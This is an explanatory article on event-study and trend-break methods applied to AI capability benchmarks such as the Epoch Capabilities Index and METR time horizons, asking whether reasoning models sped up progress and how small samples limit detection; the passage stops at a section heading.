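# Event studies of AI progress: attributing changes of pace to releases and policies, and the limits of small samples

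## What an event study of AI progress tries to show

An event study compares an outcome around a dated event with how it would have changed without the event. Economists mostly use the method to study share prices around company announcements. People who follow AI now make claims of the same form about model releases, training methods and government measures, often based on a chart in which the slope of a line changes.

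One such claim is that reasoning models sped up AI progress. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and the first were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024. The claim has three parts: the pace of progress changed, it changed at about that date, and the release of reasoning models caused the change.

The evidence that the pace changed is fairly good, but the date is less certain and the cause is harder still to establish. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the change in April 2024 on one measure and October 2024 on another. For that second measure, a post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, has the faster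 trend starting in February or March 2024, half a year before o1-preview, and several models on that trend do not reason as o1-preview does. Epoch AI also points out that, in the same few months, laboratories were using more computation for each answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Even an exact date would not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of reasoning models.

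### The counterfactual, and two ways to depart from it

The counterfactual is the path the outcome would have taken without the event, which nobody observes. For reasoning models, it is the scores that laboratories would have reached in 2025 and 2026 if none of them had found the technique. They would presumably have spent the same money and staff time on something else, so scores would still have risen, though not necessarily along the old trend. The effect of the event is the observed outcome minus the counterfactual, so any error in estimating the counterfactual causes an error of the same size in the estimated effect.

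An event can move an outcome in two basic ways. A level shift is a one-off jump that leaves the later growth rate unchanged. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose an invented index starts at 100 and grows 8 points a year, and an event happens at year 3. With *L* for the level shift and *S* for the slope change, the index after the event is

index(*t*) = 100 + 8*t* + *L* + *S* × (*t* − 3)

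and before the event it is just 100 + 8*t*. The table sets *L* to 6 points and *S* to 4 points a year, first separately and then together.

| Year | No event | Level shift only | Slope change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 116 | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| 3 (just after the event) | 124 | 130 | 124 | 130 |
| 4 | 132 | 138 | 136 | 142 |
| 4.5 | 136 | 142 | 142 | 148 |
| 5 | 140 | 146 | 148 | 154 |

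At year 4.5 the level shift and the slope change give the same score, 142. An analyst with one new model, released eighteen months after the event, could not tell them apart. By year 10, however, the level shift still adds 6 points to the forecast, while the slope change adds 28. Epoch AI reports both changes for reasoning models, a jump followed by a steeper line.

### What the vertical axis measures

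Any single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with a score, covers a narrow range of ability. Early models score near zero on a hard one and later models all score near 100% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by placing scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it:

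score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ( α<sub>b</sub> × (C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>) )

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one two units above scores 88%. Since many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks; the index now draws on Epoch AI's set of 41. Because everything is fitted together, a new result can slightly change the capability scores of old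 models, including those in a study's "before" period. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, computes its own version, the AECI, probably from a larger set of internal benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd's blog.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in a more familiar unit, time. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so analysts take their logarithms. METR's old estimate was a doubling every seven months, which *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, converts to growth of about 3.3 times a year. Plotted in minutes, a series that doubles at a steady rate looks flat for years and then shoots up. In natural logarithms, every doubling adds 0.69, whether from 5 minutes to 10 or from 5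 hours to 10, so the series becomes a straight line. Analysts test for a change in the slope of that line, about 1.19 a year in this case, because a test on the raw minutes would show acceleration in any steady exponential.

Most analyses then keep only the frontier series, the models that each set a new best score when released. The fitted trends use 23 of the roughly two hundred models in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Ten are non-reasoning models and thirteen are reasoning models, with a separate frontier for each type. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, is excluded because Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scored three points higher. Noise in the scores also affects which models qualify. GPT-5 Pro entered the series with 150.29 against GPT-5's 150.00, but the 90% interval on its score runs from 148.88 to 152.47, so a small revision could have removed it.

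Frequent releases can also look like fast progress in a frontier series, since a laboratory can deliver the same improvement in one large step or five small ones. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis on numbered releases from three large laboratories and on two daily series, one carrying the best score forward and one drawing a line between successive records. Its main conclusions held in every case.

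### "Twice as fast" on which scale?

The size of an ECI point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and says that absolute values and slopes mean nothing by themselves. Changing the size of a point doesn't affect the ratio between two growth rates. If every point became three points, growth of 8 points a year would become 24 and growth of 16 would become 48, and the second would still be twice the first.

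A nonlinear change of scale can change the measured size of a speed-up, even though the models are the same. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the ECI corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If the pace rises from 5 points a year to 10, progress in points is twice as fast. Starting from a horizon of one hour, the old pace would add 60 minutes over the next year and the new pace would add 180, so progress in minutes is three times as fast. Over two years, the gains are 180 and 900 minutes, a factor of five.

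*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, also on LessWrong, is less critical of measures that estimate a real-world quantity, such as time horizons. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts neither time horizons nor the ECI as a scale for measuring advances. If horizons double every six months and an hour of horizon always represents the same amount of capability, then the latest seven months always brought a larger advance than all of history before them, which hardly anyone believes. The ECI's intervals also depend on an assumption, that the S-curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling in place of the curve, and Lewis notes that it fitted the scores about equally well (R² of 0.868 and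 0.864, where 1 would be a perfect fit). So the data rank the models reasonably well but do little to determine the distances between them.

A commenter under the post replied that the ECI and the time horizon measure the same thing in different units, so a straight line on one is an exponential on the other. Ho and colleagues found evidence for this, with estimated capability predicting the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. This reconciles the two charts but doesn't resolve Lewis's complaint, because it doesn't show that either measure is linear in capability.

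A better but narrower reply is mathematical. A smooth change of scale multiplies the growth rate at each moment by the steepness of the conversion curve at the current score. If only the slope changes, the score is the same just before and just after, so the multiplier cancels out of the ratio of the two growth rates. In the example above, the first month's gain is 3.6 minutes at the old pace and 7.3 at the new one, which is close to a factor of two even in minutes. A sudden change of slope therefore shows up on any smoothly rescaled measure, but its size over a year or two depends on the scale. The result is less reliable if the level also shifts at the same date, because the scores before and after are then at different points on the curve, where the steepness can differ.

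This reply would fail if the scale itself were distorted at the same point, and Lewis suggests it may have been. Around 2024, benchmark makers turned to harder tests of mathematics, code and many-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. In his words, "You start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models." Lewis grants that his evidence fits an undistorted scale equally well, and that he did not refit the index on only the earlier or only the later benchmarks. The worry is still serious, because a second measure that made the same switch at the same time would not be independent confirmation.

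### Capabilities, beliefs and use

Lewis ends by calling economic indicators perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress. They have proper units, but they help answer a different question, and event studies of AI quite often go wrong by switching from one question to another.

Analysts look for an event's effect on capabilities, meaning what systems can do, in the ECI or the time horizon. The effect on beliefs, meaning what people expect, appears in forecasts and in market prices such as bond yields. Beliefs respond to surprise, so a model that is exactly on the old trend can raise share prices if investors had expected a slowdown, while a large advance that everyone expected may have no effect. The effect on use concerns how many people and firms use AI, for which tasks, and with what result. It depends on price, access, regulation and habit as well as on capability, and may arrive years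 later or not at all.

The date of the event also depends on whether a study measures capabilities, beliefs or use. For capabilities, the relevant date may be the day a laboratory got a training method to work, months before anyone outside knew. For beliefs, it is the day the news came out, even if it leaked. For use, it is the day customers got access. A study that uses the public release date for all three will misdate at least one of them.

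### The designs and their vocabulary

The research designs differ in where they get the counterfactual.

- A trend-break model extends the line from before the event and measures how far later observations depart from it.
- An event study in the narrow sense used in finance takes the change over a few days around the news and subtracts the change expected on ordinary days.
- Difference-in-differences takes the change in an affected group and subtracts the change in an unaffected group over the same period.
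- A synthetic control replaces the unaffected group with a weighted average of unaffected units, chosen to match the affected unit before the event.

The last two require a comparison group that the event did not affect. Such a group is hard to find for reasoning models because, according to Epoch AI's list, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all released one within six months of o1-preview.

Every design produces an estimate with some error. Suppose a study of the invented index finds a slope change of 4 points a year, with a standard error of 2.5. This means that chance alone would typically put such an estimate about 2.5 points from the true value. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. It is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, which here gives −0.9 to 8.9 points a year. The data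 are compatible with no change and also with a doubling of the pace. In a real study, Ho and colleagues estimated frontier growth at 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. AI has only one history, so the repetitions are imaginary, and much of the statistical difficulty is in deciding how to imagine them.

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the event had no effect. In the invented study it is about 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the event had no effect.

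Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. If the true slope change were 4 points a year, a 50% acceleration, a study with a standard error of 2.5 would detect it at the 0.05 threshold only about 36% of the time. Epoch AI's report found no acceleration in only one measure, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. Progress there may really have kept its old pace, since the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break.

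## Finding a change of pace in capability scores

To look for a change of pace, analysts fit a line that may jump or bend at some date and check how much better it fits than a plain straight line. Statisticians call this segmented regression. For a score *y* at time *t* and a breakpoint *t*₀, the model is

*y* = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*D* + *d*·(*t* − *t*₀)·*D* + error

where *D* is 0 before the breakpoint and 1 after it. Here *a* is the score at time zero and *b* is the growth rate before the breakpoint. The level shift is *c*. The slope change is *d*, so the growth rate after the breakpoint is *b* + *d*. A computer chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. For the invented index with both changes, it would find *a* = 100, *b* = 8, *c* = 6 and *d* = 4, with *t*₀ at year 3.

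Many studies set *c* to zero, which forces the two lines to meet at the breakpoint. If the outcome jumped as well as changed slope, this tends to date the change too early, because the fitted breakpoint moves towards the point where the later line, extended backwards, crosses the earlier one. That point is *c*/*d* years before the event, or 6/4 = 1.5 years in the invented index.

### Dates fixed in advance and dates found by searching

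If the analyst knows the date beforehand, the standard tool is the Chow test. It compares the squared error *S*₁ of a single line with the squared error *S*₂ of the segmented model:

*F* = [(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / *q*] ÷ [*S*₂ / (*n* − *k*)]

Here *n* is the number of observations, *k* is the number of coefficients in the segmented model, and *q* is the number of those coefficients that the single line lacks. A large *F* means the break removes more error than two extra coefficients would usually remove by chance. The analyst calls the break significant if *F* exceeds a critical value that it would exceed only 5% of the time if there were no break.

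The usual critical value is too low if the analyst chose the date by looking at the data. Any noisy series has some date at which adding a break seems to improve the fit, and a search will find it. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured this problem with 158 quarters of American output. He generated 1,000 artificial histories without a break and computed *F* at almost every date in each.

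| How the analyst gets the date and the threshold | *F* needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Date fixed in advance, threshold from the standard table | 3.1 |
| Date fixed in advance at mid-sample, threshold from the simulations | 5.5 |
| Date with the largest *F*, threshold from the simulations | 10.2 |

The threshold first rose from 3.1 to 5.5 because the standard table is only an approximation for a series that depends on its own past values, and here it was a poor one. Searching across dates then nearly doubled the threshold again. In the real data, five separate dates passed the test by the standard table. The largest *F* was 6.14, but a search through a series with no break would produce an *F* at least that large a little over 40% of the time.

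Christiano counted informal searching too. A researcher who sees a bend in a chart, remembers a big event near it and then tests that date has searched the data by eye. The standard critical value is therefore also too low for testing the release date of o1-preview, 12 September 2024. OpenAI chose that date, not an analyst, but people began to test it after the charts had bent.

The theory behind the higher threshold came from Andrews (1993), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. The search estimates a break date, which exists only under the hypothesis that there is a break, so the usual distribution of *F* doesn't hold. Andrews derived the distributions that apply instead. His best-known test takes the largest *F* over all eligible dates, but according to the manual of the statistics package Stata, tests that average over the dates detect real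 breaks much more often.

In 1998, Bai and Perron extended the search to several breaks at once. Their method compares every way of dividing the series into segments and keeps the one with the least squared error. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026), a typical application, studies car registrations in New Zealand. The study required at least ten months in each segment and used a penalty for complexity to choose the number of breaks. Its method section calls the result descriptive and claims no causal effect from the break dates alone.

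A test for breaks can also find one in a trend that curves smoothly. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that, for several smooth curves, the test rejects a straight line almost every time if given enough data, even though nothing sudden happened. A significant break is therefore good evidence that the pace was not constant, but weak evidence of an event. Testing only the famous dates can also mislead. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of AI news and the public's response to it, compared four milestone months in 2022 with eight months without milestones. The best-fitting break was in February, one of the eight ordinary months, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked eleventh out of twelve.

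### Eight points a year, then fifteen

Using the version with joined lines, Epoch AI dated the ECI's change of pace to 8 April 2024. Its data ran from December 2021 to December 2025 and covered 149 models, of which 17 set records. The analysts tried 5,000 candidate dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, and kept the one with the smallest squared error. The fitted pace was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

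An extra slope and a free date can only improve the fit, so a fair comparison with a single line needs a penalty. Two common scores include one. If *S* is the squared error and *k* the number of fitted quantities, then apart from a constant

AIC = *n*·ln(*S*/*n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n*·ln(*S*/*n*) + *k*·ln(*n*)

and lower is better. BIC penalises complexity more heavily once there are more than seven observations.

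| Model | *k* | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI converts these gaps into odds of 13.5 to 1 for the break by AIC and 5.7 to 1 by BIC. These odds probably overstate the evidence for a break, because both scores count the break date as one ordinary coefficient, and a search over 5,000 dates can fit more noise than one such coefficient can. With 17 observations, each extra coefficient raises BIC by 2.8 points. If the date counted as two coefficients, the model with a break would score 49.8, nearly the same as the single line. If it counted as three, the single line would have the better score.

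The *F* statistic supports a similar conclusion. The AIC gap implies that adding the break reduced the squared error by about 42%, which gives an *F* of about 10. The standard critical value for a known break date is 4.6. If searching for the date raised that value in the same proportion as in Christiano's simulations, it would be about 8.5. This is only a rough guide because his series was much longer and his test had one more coefficient, but it suggests that the break passes the test by a modest margin.

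Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month with an earlier version of the index, where growth went from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. They also ran their search on artificial data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further checks. Their threshold for a flag was a doubling of the pace, and the real series fell just short at 1.95 times. Since the two studies use much the same scores, their agreement on the month adds little to the evidence for a break.

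### Eight curves and a forecasting test

Fitting each curve to the early models and checking how well it predicts the later ones guards against overfitting more directly than a penalty does. Epoch AI did this in its April 2026 report and added smooth curves, which the first analysis had left out. The letters in the table stand for different coefficients in each row.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
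|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | A jump and a new pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two if BIC favours a break | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c*·ln *t*) | Pace rises, ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
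| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)<sup>*p*</sup>, with *p* above 1 | Pace rises, faster for larger *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*·e<sup>*ct*</sup> | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

The report fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. It built the last two by combining results on individual questions in roughly the way the ECI combines benchmarks. It ran each fit on the record-setting models and again on the three alternative series described earlier.

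The forecasting test uses an expanding window. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. The analysts fitted every curve to the data up to then, predicted the scores over the following months and recorded the errors. They then added one observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process to the end of the series. They summarised the errors with the root mean square error, which weights large misses more heavily than small ones. Misses of 1, 2 and 2 points, for example, give √((1 + 4 + 4)/3) ≈ 1.7. They computed it for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, having chosen six months as the main horizon beforehand. Choosing in advance matters because an analyst who has already seen the errors can often find a horizon that favours a particular curve.

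Epoch AI tested how firm each ranking was by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for the daily data, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall best in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. In a series of twenty models or fewer, a single trial is enough to reach 5%. Epoch AI calls the procedure approximate, and the later discussion of the jackknife covers how far such deletions can stand in for a confidence interval.

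For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split predicted best. After their initial jump, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test is good evidence against a constant pace but much weaker evidence for any particular alternative. The three measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

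One weakness is that the reasoning split relies on hindsight. No reasoning model was on the market in June 2024, when the first ECI window closed, so a real forecaster would not have considered that curve. The expanding window protects against coefficients that fit noise, but not against choosing the list of curves after the event. The six-month windows also overlap, so one large surprise, such as o1 in December 2024, counts against the single line several times.

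A single line predicted best on the short WeirdML V2 series, and a longer series would not necessarily show the break. On a newer benchmark, the same runs show a break on one metric but not on another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design and interpret machine-learning experiments. One metric compares how much computation a human expert and the model need to reach the same score. On that metric, frontier performance doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The other metric compares only the final scores, and it doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

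### Fourteen points against six, and which models count

In September 2026 Epoch AI analyzed the ECI again, this time splitting it by type of model instead of by date. It classified every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named models, and every later model as reasoning. Record scores rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models.

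Besides the numbers, this differs from the earlier finding of 8 and 15 in two ways. The two lines overlap for more than five months, from September 2024 to February 2025, when laboratories were still releasing both types. The newer analysis also begins in March 2023 with GPT-4, whereas the older one begins in 2021 and relies on early scores that Epoch AI calls very uncertain.

Such choices hardly affect the faster pace. A line through the thirteen reasoning models rises 14.2 points a year, or 13.9 without o1-mini, the earliest of them. The same choices change the slower pace a great deal. The last three rows below come from the scores Epoch AI published in September.

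| Models used for the slower pace | Number | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters from December 2021 to the break in April 2024 (two joined lines) | Part of 17 | 8.3 |
| Non-reasoning record-setters, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10 | 6.4 |
| The same without GPT-4 | 9 | 10.8 |
| Models that held the overall record before o1-mini | 5 | 2.3 |

GPT-4 has this much influence because it is the only record near the start of the series. It scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5 almost a year later. Reasoning models improved more than twice as fast as their predecessors if this lull counts as part of the normal pace, but only about a third faster if an analyst leaves GPT-4 out as an early outlier.

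The last row includes only overall records. This excludes four later non-reasoning models that scored between 132.7 and 135.8, because o1-mini had already scored 136.6, and GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6, because o1 had already scored 142.7. Each of the five scored higher than every earlier non-reasoning model, so leaving them out makes it look as though non-reasoning models had nearly stopped improving.

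More frequent releases can distort the measured pace of progress. Suppose a laboratory's best internal model gains a steady 12 points a year. Its best public model is on average 3 points behind the internal one if it releases every six months, and half a point behind if it releases every month. A daily series that carries the best public score forward would therefore rise by an extra 2.5 points during the switch to monthly releases, although the pace of research never changed. Drawing a line between the scores of successive releases removes most of this effect.

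Records also add noise, because a lucky score is more likely to set one. Suppose the models released in one half-year are equally capible and each measured score is off by about 1.5 points. The best of four scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of sixteen about 2.6 points too high. A fourfold rise in the number of releases would therefore give the record a one-time increase of about one point. That is too little to explain an acceleration of seven or eight points a year, but it could easily move a fitted break by some months.

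METR measures some models late and skips others because its capacity is limited, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results. A record in its series is therefore the highest score only among the models METR had time to test.

### Did the change come before o1-preview?

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the break ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending only 24 days before the first reasoning models were released. Taken literally, the interval rules out those models as the start of the acceleration.

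The requirement that the lines meet weakens that conclusion. In the two trends of September 2026, the reasoning line is at 137.3 on 12 September 2024 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The slopes differ by 7.8 points a year, so the lines cross 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, at the beginning of February 2024. If reasoning models caused the whole change, with a jump followed by a faster pace, a model that allows no jump would still tend to date the break several months too early.

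Eighteen models in Epoch AI's table held the overall record, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. The next table compares the two explanations using four curves fitted to these models' scores. *k* includes the break date, and the last column extends each curve to early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Curve | *k* | Squared error | BIC | Forecast for 3 September 2026 |
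|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2 | 166.7 | 45.8 | 164.3 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 89.3 | 37.5 | 169.3 |
| Two joined lines, bend at 29 February 2024 | 4 | 30.9 | 21.3 | 166.6 |
| Two separate lines, split at 12 September 2024 | 5 | 19.3 | 15.7 | 165.3 |

The separate lines have the lowest BIC, even after the penalty for their extra coefficient. Their Chow statistic is about 53, far above any threshold mentioned so far. The date of the bend in the joined lines is almost arbitrary, since any date between March 2023 and the end of February 2024 gives exactly the same error. This is because GPT-4 is the only model before the bend. The estimate of spring 2024 is therefore much less precise than "8 April" suggests.

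There is still evidence of an earlier change. In the sixteen weeks from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between February and June 2024, the record rose by 3.5 points, a rate of about 11 points a year, and none of the models was a reasoning model. Most plausibly, progress picked up in early 2024 after a slow year, and reasoning models then added a jump of several points and a somewhat faster pace. But those sixteen weeks include only four models, so the pickup in early 2024 may have been no more than the end of a lull.

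Persistence in the series makes such patterns easy to over-interpret. When a laboratory finds a better method, the gain carries over to every later record, so the series resembles one in which every shock is permanent. When Christiano ran a second set of simulations with permanent shocks, the critical values rose further. Such a series is hard to distinguish from a trend with a break. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests for doing so among the field's three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years.

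New models have helped answer some of these questions. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166. The reasoning trend, which Epoch AI fitted before the release, predicted 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. The non-reasoning trend, extended to the same date, would have reached 145. The quadratic forecast was three points too high, as might happen if the pace rose once and then stayed constant. But we can't tell from this score whether the trend bent in early 2024 or jumped in September, because both forecasts were within a point of it. Epoch AI's refitted index moved GPT-5.6 Sol from 161.1 to 162, so a one-point difference means little.

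### The sigmoid alternative

All the curves so far keep rising at a constant or growing pace. A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve *σ* in the ECI's formula, eventually levels off at a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to the horizons of 15 record-setting models in METR's data:

horizon = *γ* · *σ*(*δ*₁ · release date + *δ*₂)

Here *γ* is the ceiling. The important feature is the inflection point, where growth in minutes begins to slow. They estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also tried a sigmoid and put the inflection point far in the future.

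Their second model treats capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. As one technology levels off, the next drives growth, and the product can look exponential for years. They prove that it flattens once the last technology has matured, so continued growth requires new breakthroughs. In the fit to the data, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

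The simple sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to logarithms. When squared error is measured in minutes, a 10% miss on a model with a horizon of 160 minutes counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% miss on one with a horizon of 5 minutes. The sigmoid's fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models, while the exponential's fit gives percentage errors about equal weight across the whole history. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

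A single strong model's score could contradict the simple sigmoid, unlike most of the other curves. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Around that point, METR's estimates were 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the ceiling must be somewhere near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated horizon of 289 minutes in the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces. The sigmoid study did not include this model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, five days after the newest model in the study. The interval on its score runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so the score alone could not rule out the sigmoid.

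Later evidence from METR makes a ceiling near three hours very hard to defend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks. When the new estimates are combined with the old ones for early models, the time horizon still doubles every 196 days, but the trend is slightly less straight than before, which is consistent with a change of pace. By the time of METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), models had nearly exhausted the larger set as well, and METR needed longer tasks to measure stronger models.

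The two-technology model is harder to dismiss because its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so only recent results can test it fairly. The task set is nearly exhausted, so the measured horizon could flatten for lack of long tasks even if models kept improving. The ECI shows no plateau so far. GPT-6 Astra, released two months after the forecasts were due to diverge, scored in line with the existing trend.

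## How few releases limit what can be detected

A single new score, such as GPT-6 Astra's, rarely shows when or how a trend changed. An analyst can work out how many scores are needed, and over what period they must arrive, with a little algebra about fitted lines.

### The standard error of a slope

Suppose *n* models come out at times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and each score lies on a straight line apart from a random error *e*:

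*y*ᵢ = *a* + *b*·*t*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

The errors are independent of each other and have standard deviation *σ*. They include noise in the index as well as real variation in how good each release is. With *t̄* for the average release date, the least-squares estimate of the slope is

*b̂* = Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)·*y*ᵢ / Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

Putting the first formula into the second gives

*b̂* = *b* + Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)·*e*ᵢ / Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

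The estimate is therefore the true slope plus a weighted sum of the errors. The variances of independent errors add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight, so the variance of the estimate is *σ*²/Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)². The standard error is the square root of that:

SE(*b̂*) = *σ* / √Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

With three releases at years 0, 1 and 2, the distances from the average date are −1, 0 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. If *σ* is 1.5 points, the standard error of the estimated pace is 1.5/√2, or about 1.1 points a year. Releases furthest from the average date add the most to the sum of squares, which is why GPT-4 had so much influence on the estimated pace of non-reasoning models. It contributes 58% of the sum for the ten record-setters in Epoch AI's non-reasoning series.

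If laboratories release *r* models a year at a constant rate for *T* years, there are *rT* releases, and their average squared distance from the middle is about *T*²/12. The sum is then about *rT*³/12, and

SE(*b̂*) ≈ *σ* × √(12/*r*) / *T*<sup>1.5</sup>

Observing for four times as long divides the standard error by eight, whereas four times as many releases in the same period only halve it.

To test for a change of pace, the analyst subtracts the slope before the event from the slope after it. Since the two sets of errors are independent, their variances add:

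SE(change) = √(SE(before)² + SE(after)²)

### The smallest change a study can find

An estimate passes the usual 5% test if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, about half of all estimates would fall short, so the test would have 50% power. For 80% power, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of exceeding a point 0.84 standard errors below its average. The minimum detectable effect is therefore about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

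An invented frontier series grows 15 points a year with a scatter of *σ* = 1.5 points. This scatter is realistic, since in Epoch AI's September data it is about 1.2 points for the reasoning models and 2.0 for the others. Twelve releases are evenly spaced over the two years before an event, with the first at the start and the last at the end. Their sum of squares is 4.73, so the standard error of the old slope is 0.69 points a year. Eight releases are evenly spaced from start to end of the year after the event, which gives a sum of squares of 0.857 and a standard error of 1.62. The change in slope therefore has a standard error of √(0.69² + 1.62²) = 1.76, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 1.76 = 4.9 points a year.

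| Time after the event | Releases | SE of the new slope | SE of the change | Minimum detectable change, points a year | Share of the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 4.02 | 4.08 | 11.4 | 76% |
| 1 year | 8 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 4.9 | 33% |
| 2 years | 16 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 2.6 | 17% |
| 3 years | 24 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 2.2 | 14% |

Six months after the event, this study could reliably detect a doubling of the pace but not a 50% increase. The third year of data helps little because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 12 releases before the event. Even with unlimited later data, the minimum detectable change would be 2.8 × 0.69 = 1.9 points a year, or 13% of the old pace. If the first year after the event had 16 releases instead of 8, the minimum would be 3.9 points a year, compared with 2.6 if those 16 releases were spread over two years.

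These figures allow for a jump at the event as well as a change of slope. If the analyst assumes there is no jump, so that the lines meet at the event date, the six-month minimum falls from 11.4 to 9.3 points and the one-year minimum from 4.9 to 4.6. The gain is fairly small, and if there was a jump, this assumption would bias the estimated slope.

By this standard, the 2024 acceleration was easy to detect. The trend is 7.8 points a year steeper for reasoning models than for non-reasoning models, with a standard error of 1.3, and the minimum detectable effect is 3.7. But leaving out GPT-4 moves the estimated difference by more than three standard errors. The standard error doesn't include any doubt about whether the line is straight or whether every model belongs on it, because the formula assumes both.

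### Three reasons the real limits are worse

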